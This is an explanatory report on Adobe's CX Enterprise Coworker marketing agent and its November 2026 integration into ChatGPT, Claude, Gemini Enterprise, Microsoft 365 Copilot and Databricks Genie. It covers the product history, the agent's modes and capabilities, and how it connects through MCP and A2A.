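# Adobe's CX Enterprise Coworker inside ChatGPT, Claude and other AI platforms

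## What did Adobe announce in November 2026, and what was new?

Adobe CX Enterprise Coworker is an AI agent for marketing work. An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps using software tools, whereas an ordinary chatbot only answers in text. "CX" stands for customer experience, which covers all of a customer's dealings with a company, from the first advertisement to the helpline. Coworker runs on top of the marketing software that Adobe, the American company best known for Photoshop, sells to large businesses.

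On 4 November 2026 Adobe announced that its customers could use Coworker inside AI products from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Databricks. A marketer whose employer has Coworker can type a request into ChatGPT or Claude. Coworker then uses Adobe's systems to query customer data, select customers to contact or check a campaign, and the result appears in the same chat.

By 4 November, Coworker had been on general sale for almost five months, and Adobe had said since April that it could work with outside AI platforms. (An AI platform here means the product whose chat window the user types into.) Several of the five platforms also already had an earlier Adobe agent that did some of the same work. How much changed that day therefore depends on the platform and on how literally one takes Adobe's earlier statements.

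### Customer data, audiences and journeys

A large retailer, bank or airline keeps many separate records of its customers, such as purchases, website visits, app logins, opened emails and helpline calls. Its marketing department tries to join the records that belong to the same person and then decides whom to contact. An audience is a group of customers that marketers select by rules, such as everyone who bought ski clothing last winter and has ordered nothing since.

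The marketers then plan what those people will receive. A journey is a sequence of messages and decisions that a customer passes through. It might begin with an email, wait three days, send a phone notification to anyone who did not open the email, and drop anyone who has bought something in the meantime. Once the messages go out, analysts look at which ones led to purchases.

Adobe sells a separate application for most of these jobs. Adobe Experience Platform stores the customer data that the others use. Marketers use Real-Time CDP (customer data platform) to build audiences and send them to other systems, such as an advertising network. Adobe Journey Optimizer holds the journeys, and Customer Journey Analytics produces the reports. Adobe also sells Adobe Target for testing offers, Adobe Experience Manager for web pages and images, and Marketo Engage for companies that sell to other companies.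 According to the June release that put Coworker on general sale, more than 20,000 brands use Adobe's business applications (Adobe, 2026).

A team can use several of these programs for a single campaign. In Adobe's example, a retailer planning a seasonal promotion has to find the right audiences, produce images and text that fit the brand, and build customer journeys across email, web and other channels. Adobe presents Coworker as the agent that coordinates those steps from a stated goal, with people approving the plan.

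An agent can do this from inside ChatGPT only if the two companies' software has a common way to connect. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets an AI platform discover and call tools in other software. When Adobe introduced a version for Marketo Engage, it described MCP as a shared way for AI tools to read, query and act on data. To offer its software this way, a company runs a program called an MCP server, and any AI platform that follows the standard can connect to it. Coworker also uses Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard that lets one agent hand tasks to another.

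### Five platforms and seven connectors

Adobe's newsroom lists the November release as *Adobe Integrates Agentic CX Enterprise Coworker Into AI Platforms*, and the rest of the title names Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, followed by "and More". The summary, as it appears in The Agile Brand Guide's *Adobe Integrates Agentic CX Enterprise Coworker Into AI Platforms* (2026), also includes Databricks, with Amazon Web Services, IBM and Snowflake to follow.

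That summary names companies, while a Taiwanese news report, 蕃新聞's *Adobe客戶體驗AI工具全面整合 進駐五大AI平台* (2026), names the products: ChatGPT, Claude, Databricks Genie, "Gemini for business" and Microsoft Copilot, with Amazon Quick first among those to come. Adobe's setup documentation, *MCP servers*, gives two of these names more precisely as Gemini Enterprise and Microsoft 365 Copilot, the versions that Google and Microsoft sell to organisations. The difference matters most for Microsoft, which also sells GitHub Copilot for programmers and Copilot Studio for people who build their own agents.

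Databricks Genie is probably the least familiar of the five. Databricks sells data warehouses, which are large databases that combine data from across a company, and Genie lets employees ask questions about that data in ordinary language. Databricks' *Genie One* (2026), published a week after Adobe's announcement, describes a broader version that also searches company documents and has its own agent. Adobe's customers often keep sales or product data in such a warehouse, outside Adobe's systems, so their analysts may well work mostly in Genie and seldom open an Adobe application.

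Adobe's summary lists Coworker as "now available" on all five platforms, and 蕃新聞 draws no distinction between them either. Software companies usually separate a general release, which they support fully, from a beta or preview, which customers try at their own risk. Adobe made that separation for its earlier agent in April. The November accounts don't show whether Coworker is as finished in Genie as it is in Microsoft 365 Copilot. In late November, the setup documentation listed Claude, ChatGPT, Microsoft 365 Copilot, Gemini Enterprise "and more", but did not mention Genie as a place to use Coworker.

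On the same day, Adobe announced seven connectors, which 蕃新聞 also lists. Connectors bring data or tools from outside systems into Coworker. Two are for advertising: Amazon Ads and Meta's MCP server for campaigns on Meta's own services. Databricks Genie and Snowflake Cortex AI give access to data warehouses. Demandbase gives firms that sell to other businesses information about potential buyers, and RainFocus manages conferences and trade events. Microsoft Work IQ draws on the emails, files and meetings in a company's Microsoft 365 account.

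Requests travel in opposite directions for AI platforms and connectors. When someone uses Coworker in ChatGPT, the request goes from ChatGPT to Adobe. With the Amazon Ads connector, the request goes from Coworker to Amazon, so an answer about a campaign's results could include what the company spent on Amazon ads. The term is confusing because Anthropic uses "connector" for any outside tool that a user adds to Claude, so Coworker itself is a connector in Claude's menus.

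Databricks Genie is the only product on both November lists, so analysts can use Coworker from Genie and marketers can use Genie from Coworker. Microsoft is also on both lists, but with different products, and Snowflake will be once its platform follows. Customers need to decide on each direction separately, because using Coworker in another company's product exposes Adobe data to people working in that product, while using another company's product in Coworker gives Coworker access to that company's data.

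The November connectors are better understood as additions to an existing list. In April, Adobe had already promised integrations with two of the seven partners, Demandbase and RainFocus, inside its own applications. Coworker can also reach other outside systems. Adobe advertises ready-made connections to Jira, Slack and SharePoint on its product page, and *Choose an experience*, its user guide, explains how to add any other tool as a server in the settings.

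### From April to November

Adobe introduced Coworker on 20 April 2026, at its Summit conference in Las Vegas, as part of CX Enterprise, a wider system of agents and marketing applications. Coworker was not yet on sale. Adobe (2026) wrote in that day's release about its partners that Coworker "will be designed to execute tasks based on defined business goals".

The agent customers could already use in other companies' products was Adobe Marketing Agent, not CX Enterprise Coworker. Adobe announced that day that Marketing Agent was generally available in Microsoft 365 Copilot and in beta in Amazon Quick, Claude Enterprise, ChatGPT Enterprise, Gemini Enterprise and IBM watsonx Orchestrate. The security firm PromptArmor, which keeps a register of such tools, dates the Claude version to 7 April in *Adobe Marketing Agent Connector Risk*, about two weeks before the conference.

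Adobe Marketing Agent and Coworker are easy to confuse because both answer questions in plain language and work with Adobe's customer data. According to PromptArmor's listing, Marketing Agent connects to Real-Time CDP, Journey Optimizer and Customer Journey Analytics, with permission to read and write. Coworker has a broader scope. The server table in Adobe's documentation marks twelve of fifteen applications and functions as reachable through Coworker, including web content in Experience Manager and email programs in Marketo Engage. The table lists Marketing Agent separately, with its own server address, and marks it as not reachable through Coworker. Adobe therefore still ran the two as separate services as of late November.

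The April announcements also contain the first of several statements that make the later chronology hard to follow. In the release that unveiled Coworker, Adobe (2026) wrote that the product "can operate across" AI platforms from Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google Cloud, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe used almost the same sentence when Coworker went on general sale on 10 June. The sentence describes what the design allows, and Adobe had first used it before anyone could buy the product, so it is poor evidence that a customer could open Coworker in ChatGPT on 10 June.

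*Introducing CX Enterprise Coworker*, a post on Adobe's blog that was online by 19 June, is stronger evidence of earlier availability. It describes, in the present tense, a shared workspace for approvals and handoffs, "accessible from Adobe's UI or Microsoft 365 Copilot, Claude, and ChatGPT", and ends by saying the product is available today. If that was accurate, three of November's five platforms had Coworker in some form by the middle of June.

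Three days later, at the Cannes Lions advertising festival, Adobe (2026) wrote that it had "recently announced" the availability of both Coworker and Adobe Marketing Agent on platforms from Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google Cloud, Microsoft and OpenAI. But in November, Amazon was still among the companies whose platforms would get Coworker later. Most likely, the June sentence listed the two agents and five companies together without specifying which agent was available on which platform. Marketing Agent had been in beta in Amazon Quick since April, which alone would make the sentence true of Amazon. Adobe may instead have meant another Amazon product. Either way, the sentence doesn't establish that Coworker was running on all five companies' platforms in June.

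The one precise piece of news in the Cannes release was that Adobe's "CX skills" and MCP servers were now generally available in Claude Enterprise and in Microsoft 365 Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's own agent for office tasks. A skill is a set of instructions for a particular job, such as creating an audience, and the servers gave access to individual Adobe applications. With these, a customer could have Claude work on Adobe data without using Coworker. Adobe still offers this direct route, but now recommends Coworker first in its documentation.

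In September Adobe announced Coworker in ChatGPT, although its blog had already said in June that it was there. Also in September, Adobe gave the name to existing software, renaming Marketo AI, the assistant in Marketo Engage, "Co-worker for Marketo Engage" without changing its core features, according to Martech Notes' *Adobe Renames Marketo AI to Co-worker for Marketo Engage* (2026).

| AI platform | Adobe Marketing Agent in April | Coworker in Adobe's statements of June | Coworker on 4 November |
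|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Generally available | "Accessible" | Available |
| Claude | Beta | "Accessible" | Available |
| ChatGPT | Beta | "Accessible" | Available |
| Gemini Enterprise | Beta | Google Cloud named, no product | Available |
| Databricks Genie | Not listed | Not listed | Available |
| Amazon Quick | Beta | Amazon Web Services named, no product | To follow |
| IBM | Beta, in watsonx Orchestrate | Not listed | To follow |
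| Snowflake | Not listed | Not listed | To follow |

### What November added on each platform

Databricks Genie is the clearest addition, because Adobe's April and June lists of AI platforms did not include Databricks for either agent. Gemini is the next clearest. Marketing Agent had already been available there in beta, but for Coworker, Adobe had mentioned only Google Cloud, the division that sells Gemini Enterprise among other products.

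Less appears to be new in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Customers there had had Marketing Agent as a finished product since April, and Adobe said in June that Coworker was accessible from Copilot. They now have a single connection, which Adobe calls Coworker for AI platforms. Adobe describes it as one MCP server that provides access to everything in Coworker. Previously, a customer might have connected each Adobe application separately. Adobe has not said whether the server dates from November or already provided the access it described in June.

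For ChatGPT, the practical change may have been in the setup. An undated Adobe tutorial, *1.2.5 CX Enterprise Coworker with ChatGPT Enterprise*, has the user add Coworker manually as a custom server, at an address supplied by an Adobe contact. The late November documentation publishes the address, and setup usually begins with an administrator approving Coworker for the whole organisation. If the tutorial is older than the documentation, ChatGPT users could reach Coworker before November by private arrangement, and the announcement marks when Adobe opened access to its customers in general. That would also reconcile the June blog post with the later announcements, although Adobe has not said so.

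Of all the platforms, Claude is the one where it is least clear whether the agent is new. By 20 November, Anthropic's directory of tools for Claude users listed *Adobe CX Enterprise Coworker*, but the page's web address still ended in "adobe-marketing-agent". PromptArmor's register also uses the earlier name and gives the address of the Marketing Agent server, so the entry's title changed at some point. Adobe may have put the new agent behind the old listing, which would be an ordinary way to move existing users across, or it may have relabelled the old agent, as it did with Marketo AI. Either explanation fits the entry's nine tools, one of which passes a question to an Adobe agent, while the other eight let the user list or choose the organisation and data to work with. A company that connected Marketing Agent to Claude in the spring would have to ask Adobe which agent its employees are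 now using.

On 10 November, after the announcement, Adobe also added Coworker to GenStudio, its software for producing marketing content, at no extra charge to existing GenStudio customers (Constantin, 2026, *Adobe makes CX Enterprise Coworker free for GenStudio customers*).

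## What is CX Enterprise Coworker, and what work does it do?

A marketer can ask CX Enterprise Coworker to "build an audience for the spring yoga promotion", an example from Adobe's *About Coworker Chat*. Coworker plans the job, carries it out in Adobe's applications, checks the result and returns it for approval. It can also answer questions, such as why an audience shrank last week.

Adobe designed CX Enterprise Coworker with three modes. Chat handles one person's questions and tasks, Campaigns takes a small team from a goal to a finished campaign, and Projects manages long workflows that involve several departments. By late November 2026, only Chat was generally available.

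### Chat, Campaigns and Projects

Coworker Chat looks much like any other chatbot. It opens as a full page or, for some Adobe applications, inside the application. Users can attach a file to a request or point to a particular dataset or journey. According to Adobe's *Get started with Coworker Chat*, the results can include tables, which users can download as CSV files. Users can choose to see every query and file Coworker used, a short summary of them, or little more than the answer.

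Some of Adobe's suggested prompts are for fairly technical tasks, such as finding anomalies in a journey, validating a dataset, and moving schemas (which define the fields in a dataset) between sandboxes. A sandbox is a separate partition of a company's Adobe data and settings, which technical staff often use for testing. Adobe therefore seems to expect people who maintain marketing data to use Chat, as well as people who plan campaigns.

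Adobe now mostly calls Coworker Campaigns "Coworker for teams". It is a standalone application for small teams, and Adobe says typical users don't own any of its larger marketing applications. The user describes a goal and uploads a list of customers. The software then drafts a campaign plan, a set of emails in the style of the user's company and a journey for the recipients. It works mainly with email, though Adobe says it is extending the product to paid advertising and social media.

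It isn't clear whether Coworker for teams can send the campaigns it drafts. According to the June version of Adobe's guide, users could email themselves proof copies and export the finished messages, but "Launch and analyze" was still coming soon, with a planned limit of 5,000 emails a month. A later overview, Adobe's *AI in CX Enterprise applications*, lists the stages from briefing to proofing, but not sending.

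Adobe intends Projects for large companies, where one campaign can involve analysts, designers, lawyers and regional offices. Each team would describe its own workflow, set the points at which Coworker must stop for approval, and decide how much it may do on its own between those points. In late November, Adobe listed Projects as in "limited availability" and told customers to ask their account representative about future access. It had not yet published the product's documentation.

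Under the licence terms that took effect on 30 July, buyers of CX Enterprise Coworker get access to Coworker Chat. The terms don't mention the other two modes, and neither was an ordinary paid product by late November. Coworker for teams was still in a free trial, and Projects was open to only some customers. Adobe's publicity often describes Coworker running a programme for weeks and passing work between departments, which is closer to Projects than to the product most customers can buy.

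### The six capabilities

In its June blog post, Adobe said the three modes rely on six capabilities: business taxonomy, governance, long-term memory, agentic skills, an agentic workflow builder and team collaboration.

Business taxonomy is the set of definitions a company already uses. When a customer starts using Coworker, Adobe loads in the customer's audience definitions, campaign logic, brand terms and journey designs from other Adobe applications. For example, if a retailer has already defined a lapsed customer as someone who has not ordered for 90 days, a marketer who asks for lapsed customers should get that group without explaining the rule. Adobe also says that Coworker searches existing audiences, flags duplicates and follows the company's naming conventions when it creates a new audience.

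Governance covers the rules that Coworker inherits from other Adobe applications, including user permissions, consent policies and brand guidelines. Adobe says Coworker checks every action against these rules before carrying it out. For example, it should leave customers who have refused marketing emails out of an email campaign, even when the marketer asks for "everyone who bought skis". Adobe also describes a searchable log of actions, policy decisions and human approvals.

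Long-term memory keeps information from one conversation to the next. An analyst who always wants sales broken down by region could say so once and see later reports in that form. In Coworker Chat, users can read, edit and delete the stored preferences, look at a timeline of changes, or turn memory off. Adobe's blog post describes a memory shared between agents and team members that also includes the results of past campaigns. The Coworker Chat instructions cover only the individual user's preferences, so they don't confirm the shared version.

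An agentic skill might contain instructions for finding where in a journey customers stop progressing, including which data to query and what to compare. Coworker loads a skill when it seems relevant, and users can also call one up by typing a slash. They can open the full text of any installed skill, so a company can see how Coworker approaches a job. A plugin bundles several skills with connections to outside tools so users can install them together.

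The workflow builder lets a team describe a repeatable process in ordinary language. With price-drop alerts, for example, someone has to refresh the audience, update the content and adjust the rules every week. A team could describe that routine once and require approval before any message goes out. Adobe says teams can fix the order of the steps or let Coworker choose it. A bank might require lawyers to review every offer before customers see it, but let Coworker choose the order in which it gathers background data.

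Team collaboration puts people and the agent in a shared workspace. If Coworker drafted a credit card offer, for example, the legal department would receive the draft with a deadline and the responsible role named, and the department's decision would return to the same project thread. Adobe aims to reduce the time work spends waiting in inboxes.

The workflow builder and team collaboration closely match Adobe's description of Projects, but Chat shows less sign of them. Chat's customisation page has tabs for skills, integrations, marketplaces, plugins and memory, but none for designing a workflow or assigning an approval to a colleague. Adobe's staff can define approval workflows when they set up Coworker for a company, so Chat customers may have some of these features in another form.

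### How Coworker coordinates narrower agents

Before Coworker, Adobe had built agents for specific jobs, such as Audience Agent and Journey Agent, and Adobe Experience Platform Agent Orchestrator, software that routes requests to the appropriate agents. Users reached these agents through AI Assistant, Adobe's earlier chatbot.

Adobe (2025) explained the process in a security overview six months before it announced Coworker. When a user enters a question, the software first checks that the question complies with Adobe's acceptable-use rules and that the user has permission to ask that type of question. It then sends the question to a large language model, the kind of AI behind products such as ChatGPT. The model chooses one or more agents, and Agent Orchestrator combines their results into one answer.

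Suppose a marketer asks which of the company's audiences are the largest. The operational insights agent sends the language model the question, a description of the database tables and some sample queries. The agent then applies the user's permissions and runs a query, which typically produces a small table. The model turns the table into sentences and explains the query, so the marketer can check whether it matched the question. The agent works with information about audiences, such as names, definitions and sizes, and does not read the profiles of the customers in them.

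Coworker runs on the CX Enterprise harness, a newer system that Adobe describes as "an evolution" of Agent Orchestrator. A harness is software that gives a language model tools, instructions and memory, and keeps it working through a job. Adobe says that its harness can split a complex task into parts that run at the same time, and that it retries steps that fail.

The harness changes how much a developer has to plan in advance. Daniel Sheinberg, a senior director of product management at Adobe, told the trade publication TechTarget that the harness can use prebuilt agents and can also work out how to combine skills from a library. The harness also adds fixed business rules, according to TechTarget's *Adobe releases Coworker marketing orchestration 'super agent'*. For example, a rule that a manager must approve each campaign applies every time, even though a language model may handle the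 same request differently each time.

Adobe's documentation for Chat fits Sheinberg's account. Its example of the activity summary above an answer shows that Coworker loaded three skills and read a file, but doesn't mention a named agent. Adobe still describes its specialised agents as complementary to Coworker, which it calls the "team captain". Adobe is moving eligible customers from AI Assistant and the older agents to Coworker Chat in stages, according to its *CX Enterprise Coworker Trial*.

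### The language models and the NVIDIA runtime

Adobe has not named the language model that does the planning and writing in Coworker Chat. Its 2025 security overview named the model suppliers for Agent Orchestrator, but not the specific models. Customers whose Adobe data sat in Microsoft's cloud used OpenAI models through Microsoft's Azure service, while those on Amazon's cloud normally used Llama, a family of models from Meta. Coworker may use the same suppliers, but this market can change a lot in a year, and Adobe has substantially redesigned the harness.

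NVIDIA's Nemotron models are the only ones Adobe has publicly linked to Coworker. They are open models, which other companies can run themselves. In April Adobe announced that it was integrating Nemotron and NVIDIA OpenShell into Coworker. It did not say which tasks Nemotron would perform or whether every customer's requests would pass through it.

OpenShell is a runtime, the environment in which a program runs. It isolates each agent and applies the company's policies to what the agent can do. For example, a policy might stop an agent from opening files outside an approved folder. OpenShell enforces this restriction from outside the language model, so it would hold even if the model made a poor decision. Companies can run OpenShell in the cloud or on their own premises, and Adobe presented the combination in its launch release as a way to serve regulated industries. A likely customer is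 a bank that must keep certain work inside its own systems.

NVIDIA's *Autonomous AI at Scale* advertised a live demonstration of Coworker on OpenShell and Nemotron for 21 April, the second day of Adobe's conference. On 15 October Adobe announced a further expansion of the partnership, to speed up what it calls "agentic creation". None of this shows that the standard version of Coworker Chat runs on OpenShell. A company relying on OpenShell's protection would need to confirm this with Adobe.

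### Raising cross-sell by three percent

Adobe's best-known example of Coworker at work, from its April release on CX Enterprise, is a hypothetical marketing team that wants to increase its cross-sell performance by three percent (Adobe, 2026). Cross-selling means selling an additional product to an existing customer, as when a bank offers a credit card to someone who already has a current account. Coworker would assemble the audiences, images and performance data for a targeted offer and draw up a plan. Once people had approved the plan, Coworker would help run the campaign and monitor the results against the goal.

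**The goal.** Adobe's documentation confirms that users can give Coworker Chat a goal in plain language, but its examples, such as building a single audience, are smaller and more specific than this one. Adobe also doesn't fully explain the three percent increase. If 10,000 of a bank's 100,000 account holders have its credit card, a three percent increase means 300 more cardholders, while a three percentage point increase means 3,000 more. The team would have to specify which it wants and by when.

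The documentation also confirms the planning step. Chat has a Plan mode, in which Coworker proposes a series of steps and waits. For the bank, the plan might be to find account holders who travel often, estimate how many there are, prepare an offer with no foreign transaction fees, and build a journey of two emails and a phone notification.

Adobe promises on its product page that Coworker "never acts without your approval", but according to its documentation, "Coworker Chat starts the work right away" unless the user has turned on Plan mode. Adobe recommends Plan mode for complex tasks and tasks that change data. It also says that Coworker returns finished work for approval. This gives the user some protection if the work is a draft, but less if Coworker has already changed something that other people use.

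Companies seem to want a lot of human control for now. At Adobe's London conference, its executives described four levels of autonomy to the analyst Nick Patience: AI that assists a person, AI that needs a person's approval, AI that a person supervises, and full autonomy. Patience (2026) reported in *Adobe CX Enterprise CoWorker is Ready* that most customers were at level one or two, and that Adobe's near-term goal was to move them to level three. His firm, Futurum, discloses that it works with many technology companies, including those in the article, but this is a modest claim for Adobe to make about its own customers.

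Adobe's marketing material describes most of the parts needed to run a campaign with Coworker. According to *Agentic Workflows in CX Enterprise Coworker*, Coworker can show how an audience grows or shrinks as its criteria change, build a journey from a description and uploaded images, and set up experiments in Adobe Target. The documentation confirms that Chat works with the applications concerned and can take actions in them. It does not walk through a complete campaign from the first query to the first message sent, so the only support for the full sequence is Adobe's marketing description.

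**Monitoring** is the step with the least support in the documentation. When Adobe announced general availability, it said Coworker could constantly monitor performance and adjust its workflows to meet a goal. But the Chat documentation describes a conversation in which Coworker works after someone sends a message. A marketer can return each week and ask how the offer is doing, but unattended monitoring over several months sounds more like Projects, which Adobe advertises as "always-on".

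Even good monitoring would not show whether the campaign had worked, because more people may take out credit cards before the summer holidays whatever the bank sends them. To find out how many extra cards the campaign sold, the bank would need to withhold the offer from a random group of similar customers and compare them with those who received it. Coworker can set up experiments, which could help, but Adobe's example does not include a comparison group.

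### Coworker in GenStudio

The cross-sell campaign also needs emails, images and web pages, and large companies need many versions of each. Adobe's customers can produce this material in GenStudio, where Coworker has been available since 10 November.

Constantin reported that Coworker in GenStudio can draft a campaign brief, assess the target audience and produce versions of an image or other item for different channels and countries. Depending on the customer's licences, it works across Experience Manager, Workfront (project management), Frame.io (video review) and GenStudio for Performance Marketing (ad production). A designer could ask for a product image in the sizes three social networks require, then ask whether the results follow the company's brand rules.

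Brand Intelligence, a separate system that Adobe (2026) introduced in April, performs that check. It learns partly from a company's written guidelines, which might specify the logo's position or ban certain words. Varun Parmar, who runs GenStudio at Adobe, told the technology news site SiliconANGLE that the system also infers the current guidelines from creative staff's reviews, approvals and rejections. If art directors keep rejecting photographs with dark backgrounds, Brand Intelligence could start to flag such photographs, even though no written rule forbids them.

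A system that learns from reviewers' decisions can also learn from bad ones. Reviewers may approve a weak design because a deadline is close, or reject a good one for reasons unrelated to the brand. *Adobe expands AI assistant into creative workflows* (Gillin, 2026) reports that administrators can inspect and override what the system has inferred. Parmar told Constantin that when Brand Intelligence's assessment of a piece differs from a human reviewer's, the human has the final say. That rule only helps when a person reviews the piece, and companies buy automated checks partly because their staff can't review everything they produce.

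Adobe also demonstrated a longer sequence at the launch. Coworker retrieved a user's project assignments, researched an audience's characteristics, worked with an AI copywriting agent and tested the proposed designs on synthetic audiences. Synthetic audiences simulate how groups of customers might respond. They can give a designer a quick first reaction, but they may be wrong about what real people like. The platform can also survey real people, so a team could check the simulated reactions before spending money on the campaign.

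## How does Coworker work inside ChatGPT or Claude?

When a marketer uses Coworker inside ChatGPT, two AI systems work on the request. ChatGPT's language model reads the message and passes the job to Adobe's Coworker, which does the work and returns a result. ChatGPT's model then turns that result into an answer. Coworker works the same way inside Claude, with one of Anthropic's models in place of OpenAI's.

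### From the chat window to Adobe and back

The AI platform and Adobe's systems communicate through MCP. Anthropic introduced the standard in 2024, according to *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026). The latest version of the specification dates from 28 July 2026.

The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work between a host, its clients and the servers they connect to. The host is the application the user has open, in this case ChatGPT. It runs a separate client for each outside service, which connects only to that service's server. Adobe runs the server for Coworker. If a company has connected ChatGPT to both Coworker and a document store, ChatGPT runs two clients and controls what passes between them.

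Suppose a marketer at a telecoms company asks ChatGPT, "How have fibre sales gone over the last two months?" Before ChatGPT can pass the question to Adobe's server, it has to request a list of the server's tools. The list gives each tool's name, a plain-language description and the inputs the tool accepts. It can depend on the user's permissions, so two colleagues may get different lists.

ChatGPT's model then compares the question with the tool descriptions and decides whether to use a tool. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) calls this "model-controlled". The marketer doesn't have to mention Coworker, but the model may pick the wrong tool. For example, if the company has also connected ChatGPT to a sales database, the model could query that instead. Naming Coworker in the request makes this less likely.

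To use the tool, the client sends the server a short structured message. The example below follows the format in the specification, with an invented tool name and inputs:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "ask_coworker",
    "arguments": {
      "request": "Show fibre purchases by week for the last two months",
      "sandbox": "production"
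    }
  }
}
```

The `id` lets the client match the reply to the request. The `method` specifies that the server should run a tool, and `params` contains the tool's name and the inputs ChatGPT's model wrote for it. Here the model has made a casual question more precise.

Adobe's server checks the user's sign-in and hands the request to Coworker. Coworker might look up which dataset records purchases, write a query, run it in Customer Journey Analytics and check the output. The server then replies under the request's `id` with text, an image or structured data such as a table. If something goes wrong, it returns an error message. If a date is in the wrong format, for example, ChatGPT's model can use the message to correct the request and try again.

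Some jobs take more than one exchange. A server can reply that it needs more information, such as which of two similar audiences the user meant. The client gets the answer from the user and resends the original request with it attached.

Jobs can also run in the background while the user waits. *How to connect Adobe Marketing Agent MCP to Claude Cowork*, a guide from Composio, which sells tool connections, lists tools for managing such jobs in Adobe's earlier agent, including one that checks the status of a running task and another that submits the user's decision to complete or cancel a plan, such as creating an audience. Coworker needs an equivalent for long jobs, though Adobe may have built it differently.

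Under MCP's design, a server receives only the information it needs, and the full conversation stays with the host. This keeps the rest of the chat from Adobe, but Coworker may lack context as a result. If the marketer asked ten messages ago to leave business customers out of all figures, Coworker can apply that rule only if ChatGPT's model includes it in the request. The MCP specification recommends that applications show users a tool's inputs before calling the server, to prevent data leaks. The marketer can also check those inputs for missing conditions.

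ChatGPT's model can also introduce errors when it relays Coworker's answer, for example by reducing an eight-week sales table to "sales rose steadily". A marketer who needs the exact figures should ask for the full table.

Users choose a sandbox, or partition of the company's Adobe data, once and expect Coworker to use it for later questions too. But the July version of MCP removed sessions, which let a server treat a series of requests as one continuous visit, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). A server that needs to keep information between requests now gives the client an identifier, which the language model repeats in later requests.

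Adobe has not explained how Coworker keeps track of which sandbox the user chose. Its server may store the choice under the user's account, or it may still use an older version of MCP that has sessions. If Coworker instead relies on ChatGPT's model to repeat the choice, the model could lose it in a long conversation, and Coworker would answer from the wrong data. It therefore makes sense to ask which sandbox is active before changing anything.

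### What A2A adds

MCP presents the connected system as a set of tools, each with defined inputs and outputs. A2A connects agents to each other. An agent that uses A2A publishes a description of its abilities. Other agents can then send it tasks, follow their progress over hours or days, and answer its questions as it works.

蕃新聞 reports that the two standards let Coworker run on several AI platforms without extensive rewriting for each one. Neither that report nor Adobe's June release links A2A to a particular platform. Adobe's instructions for ChatGPT and Claude cover only MCP servers, and Databricks also says its connection to Coworker uses MCP. Adobe names Microsoft 365 Copilot and Gemini Enterprise among the platforms that can use Coworker's MCP server.

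Of the five platforms, Copilot seems the most likely to use A2A to reach Coworker, because users there pick Coworker from a menu of agents. But Adobe doesn't name the protocol in its tutorial, so there is no public evidence that any of the five sends requests to Coworker through A2A. Adobe may use A2A elsewhere, such as when Coworker hands work to another company's agent.

The distinction between MCP and A2A matters fairly little to users, because an MCP tool that accepts a whole job in ordinary language and passes it to an agent does much of what A2A was designed to do.

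### Three routes to Adobe's applications

Adobe offers three ways to use AI with its marketing applications. It recommends first considering Coworker in Adobe's own interface, which requires no server address and no changes to an AI platform. For customers who can't or don't want to use that, it suggests Coworker for AI platforms, which uses a single MCP server. The last option is to connect an AI platform to the separate MCP server of each Adobe application the customer uses.

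The main technical difference is which AI system plans the work. One of Adobe's examples for its MCP servers is finding and fixing a web page that loses potential buyers. With separate servers, Claude would have to query Customer Journey Analytics through one server, identify the content at fault, and edit the page through the Experience Manager server. With Coworker for AI platforms, Claude could pass on the whole job, and Coworker would choose the steps using the skills and company definitions Adobe has loaded into it.

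The separate servers may suit a company that has built its own workflows in Claude or ChatGPT and wants to control each step. They also work with programming tools such as Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex. But the two routes don't cover the same applications, as Adobe's table of servers showed in late November.

| Application or function | Own MCP server | Through Coworker | What Adobe lists |
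|---|---|---|---|
| Journey Optimizer | Yes | Yes | Review journeys, campaigns and channel settings |
| Customer Journey Analytics | Yes | Yes | Query reports, find data views, build workspaces |
| Adobe Analytics | Yes | Yes | Find report suites, create segments and workspaces |
| Target | Public beta, read-only | Yes | Review tests, offers, audiences and results |
| Real-Time CDP | Public beta, read-only, approved customers | Yes | Search audiences, data sources and destinations |
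| Experience Manager | Yes | Yes | Manage pages and images, check them against brand rules |
| Experience Manager Cloud Manager | Yes | No | Manage environments, code repositories and releases |
| Adobe Marketing Agent | Yes | No | Analyse audiences, diagnose data problems, build business-to-business journeys |
| Workfront | Yes | No | Manage projects, plans and content approvals |
| Marketo Engage | Yes | Yes | Manage forms, leads, emails and bulk operations |
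| Experience Platform | No | Yes | Find datasets, browse schemas, manage sandboxes |
| Campaign Classic | No | Yes | Run queries and scripts, control workflows |
| Experimentation | No | Yes | Report on experiments, plan sample sizes |
| GenStudio for Performance Marketing | No | Yes | View ad performance and insights about images and text |
| Journey Optimizer B2B Edition | No | Yes | Manage business-to-business journeys and buying groups |

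The choice of route matters for Real-Time CDP because its own server is read-only. A marketer who connects ChatGPT to that server can search existing audiences but can't create one. Adobe's tutorials use Coworker to create audiences. Adobe plans to add write tools to the Target server when that server leaves beta, but the table lists no such plan for Real-Time CDP.

The table labels only the Target and Real-Time CDP servers "read-only". The Journey Optimizer entry doesn't have that label, but it mentions only reviewing, so the server may not be able to edit journeys. The Workfront server has both read and write tools. According to Adobe, the read tools are on by default, but the customer's Workfront administrator has to turn on the write tools.

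Adobe's documentation is inconsistent about which applications are available through Coworker. The server table shows Workfront as unavailable, but another Adobe list includes it among the applications where Coworker Chat is "available now". The table also includes Journey Optimizer B2B Edition, which the other list marks as "coming soon". Adobe says that everything in Coworker is available through Coworker for AI platforms, so at least one list must be out of date, unless some functions work only in Adobe's interface. A company that needs Workfront in ChatGPT can use the separate server.

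### The CX Coworker Gateway

In August 2026 Adobe was using a different name, CX Coworker Gateway, for a single MCP connection to several of its applications. Adobe's *Access CX Coworker Gateway tools* lists six groups of tools. Those for Customer Journey Analytics and Adobe Analytics were available, those for Real-Time CDP, Experience Platform and Journey Optimizer were in beta, and Workfront's were in preview. Adobe had to enable the Gateway for each customer's organisation. Supported products included Claude, ChatGPT and several programming tools.

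Coworker for AI platforms looks like the Gateway's successor. Both replace many connections with one, and by November the web address for installing the Gateway led to a general guide to Coworker that doesn't mention the Gateway. But Adobe has not announced a name change, and the descriptions of the two products differ in substance.

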